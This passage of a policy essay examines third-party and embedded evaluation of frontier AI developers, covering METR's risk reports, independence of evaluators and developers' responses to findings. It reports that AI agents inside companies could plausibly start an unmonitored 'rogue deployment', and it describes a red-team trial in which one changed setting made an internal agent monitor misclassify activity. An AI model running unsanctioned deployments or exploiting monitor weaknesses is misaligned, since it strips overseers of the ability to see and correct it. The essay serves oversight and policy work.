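Scott Singer and colleagues support California's approach, but their Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify*, says the state will have to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but the company will pass easily if those promises are vague.

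### Evaluators inside the company

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AI gets less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, accepts in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. But it recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the companies.

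METR has shown that outsiders with better access can reach conclusions few companies would volunteer in a reporting template. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains.

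METR handled confidentiality by writing a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. A company could therefore withhold a supporting fact but could not rewrite the conclusion. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise that ran from August to October 2026.

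*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes even closer access for evaluators, who would work inside a developer's offices and have similar access to systems, staff and documents to employees doing comparable work. In a trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. An outsider who only had a report would have had almost no chance of finding this, however precise the report's fields were.

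Embedded evaluators can also question incomplete evidence while they are still on site. During the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research asked OpenAI how it had compiled its data and requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they had only six days in the office and couldn't query the model involved. The volume of material forced them to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

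Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but a voluntary arrangement lets the company set many of the terms. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A company could use such a clause to suppress results after inviting scrutiny, so it would be better to require a public notice of any withdrawal.

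Developers have some legitimate concerns about embedded assessments. Evaluators may overhear commercial secrets unrelated to their work, though supervised workspaces, restricted devices and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce the risk of leaks. Courts can also force evaluators to hand over what they find. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. If embedded assessments are voluntary, a developer that accepts one may therefore face more legal risk than a competitor that refuses, which is a strong reason to require them of every large developer.

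Evaluators' time may be scarcer than money. Placing three evaluators at each of five companies would take only 15 full-time staff, but few organisations are qualified to do this work, and the same people also test models before release. Developers would have to provide equipment, security checks and staff to answer questions. Those costs look modest compared with a serious incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach temporarily slowed its model development and caused expensive delays to its research.

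Independence is harder to secure. METR depends on companies for access to models and for the credits it uses to run them, and it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. An evaluator may worry about losing access if it criticises a company too harshly, even if the company never threatens to withdraw it. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then promised a few days later to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic controlled the access in both cases, though its decisions may have been reasonable.

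People also move between the organisations. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California agency that receives incident reports. Such moves spread expertise, but they can make evaluators reluctant to offend a future employer. Some American bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would help, as would a legal right of access and funding that doesn't depend on the company under review.

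### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

A good evaluation may change little if the developer can ignore it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It identified 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk in a particular company's models, and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of a broader group of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

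The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A response counted only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and publicly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a vulnerability without saying so would be counted the same as one that ignored it. The lead author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the proposal for embedded assessments, so the two works are not fully independent support for stronger oversight.

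Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by adding one more field that lists every significant finding outsiders had sent them or published since the last report, with the date, the action they took and the evidence that it worked. They could answer "No action" if they gave a reason. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar follow-up report for embedded assessments, in which the developer says which recommendations it will adopt and later describes its progress.

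This field would be unusually hard to fill with uninformative text, because the evaluators would have their own list of findings. If Larkfield reported four findings and METR had published six, readers could identify the missing two. An evaluator could also rerun the test behind each finding to see whether the fix worked. The field would be less reliable for findings that evaluators had agreed to keep confidential, so those agreements should at least let them publish the number of confidential findings.
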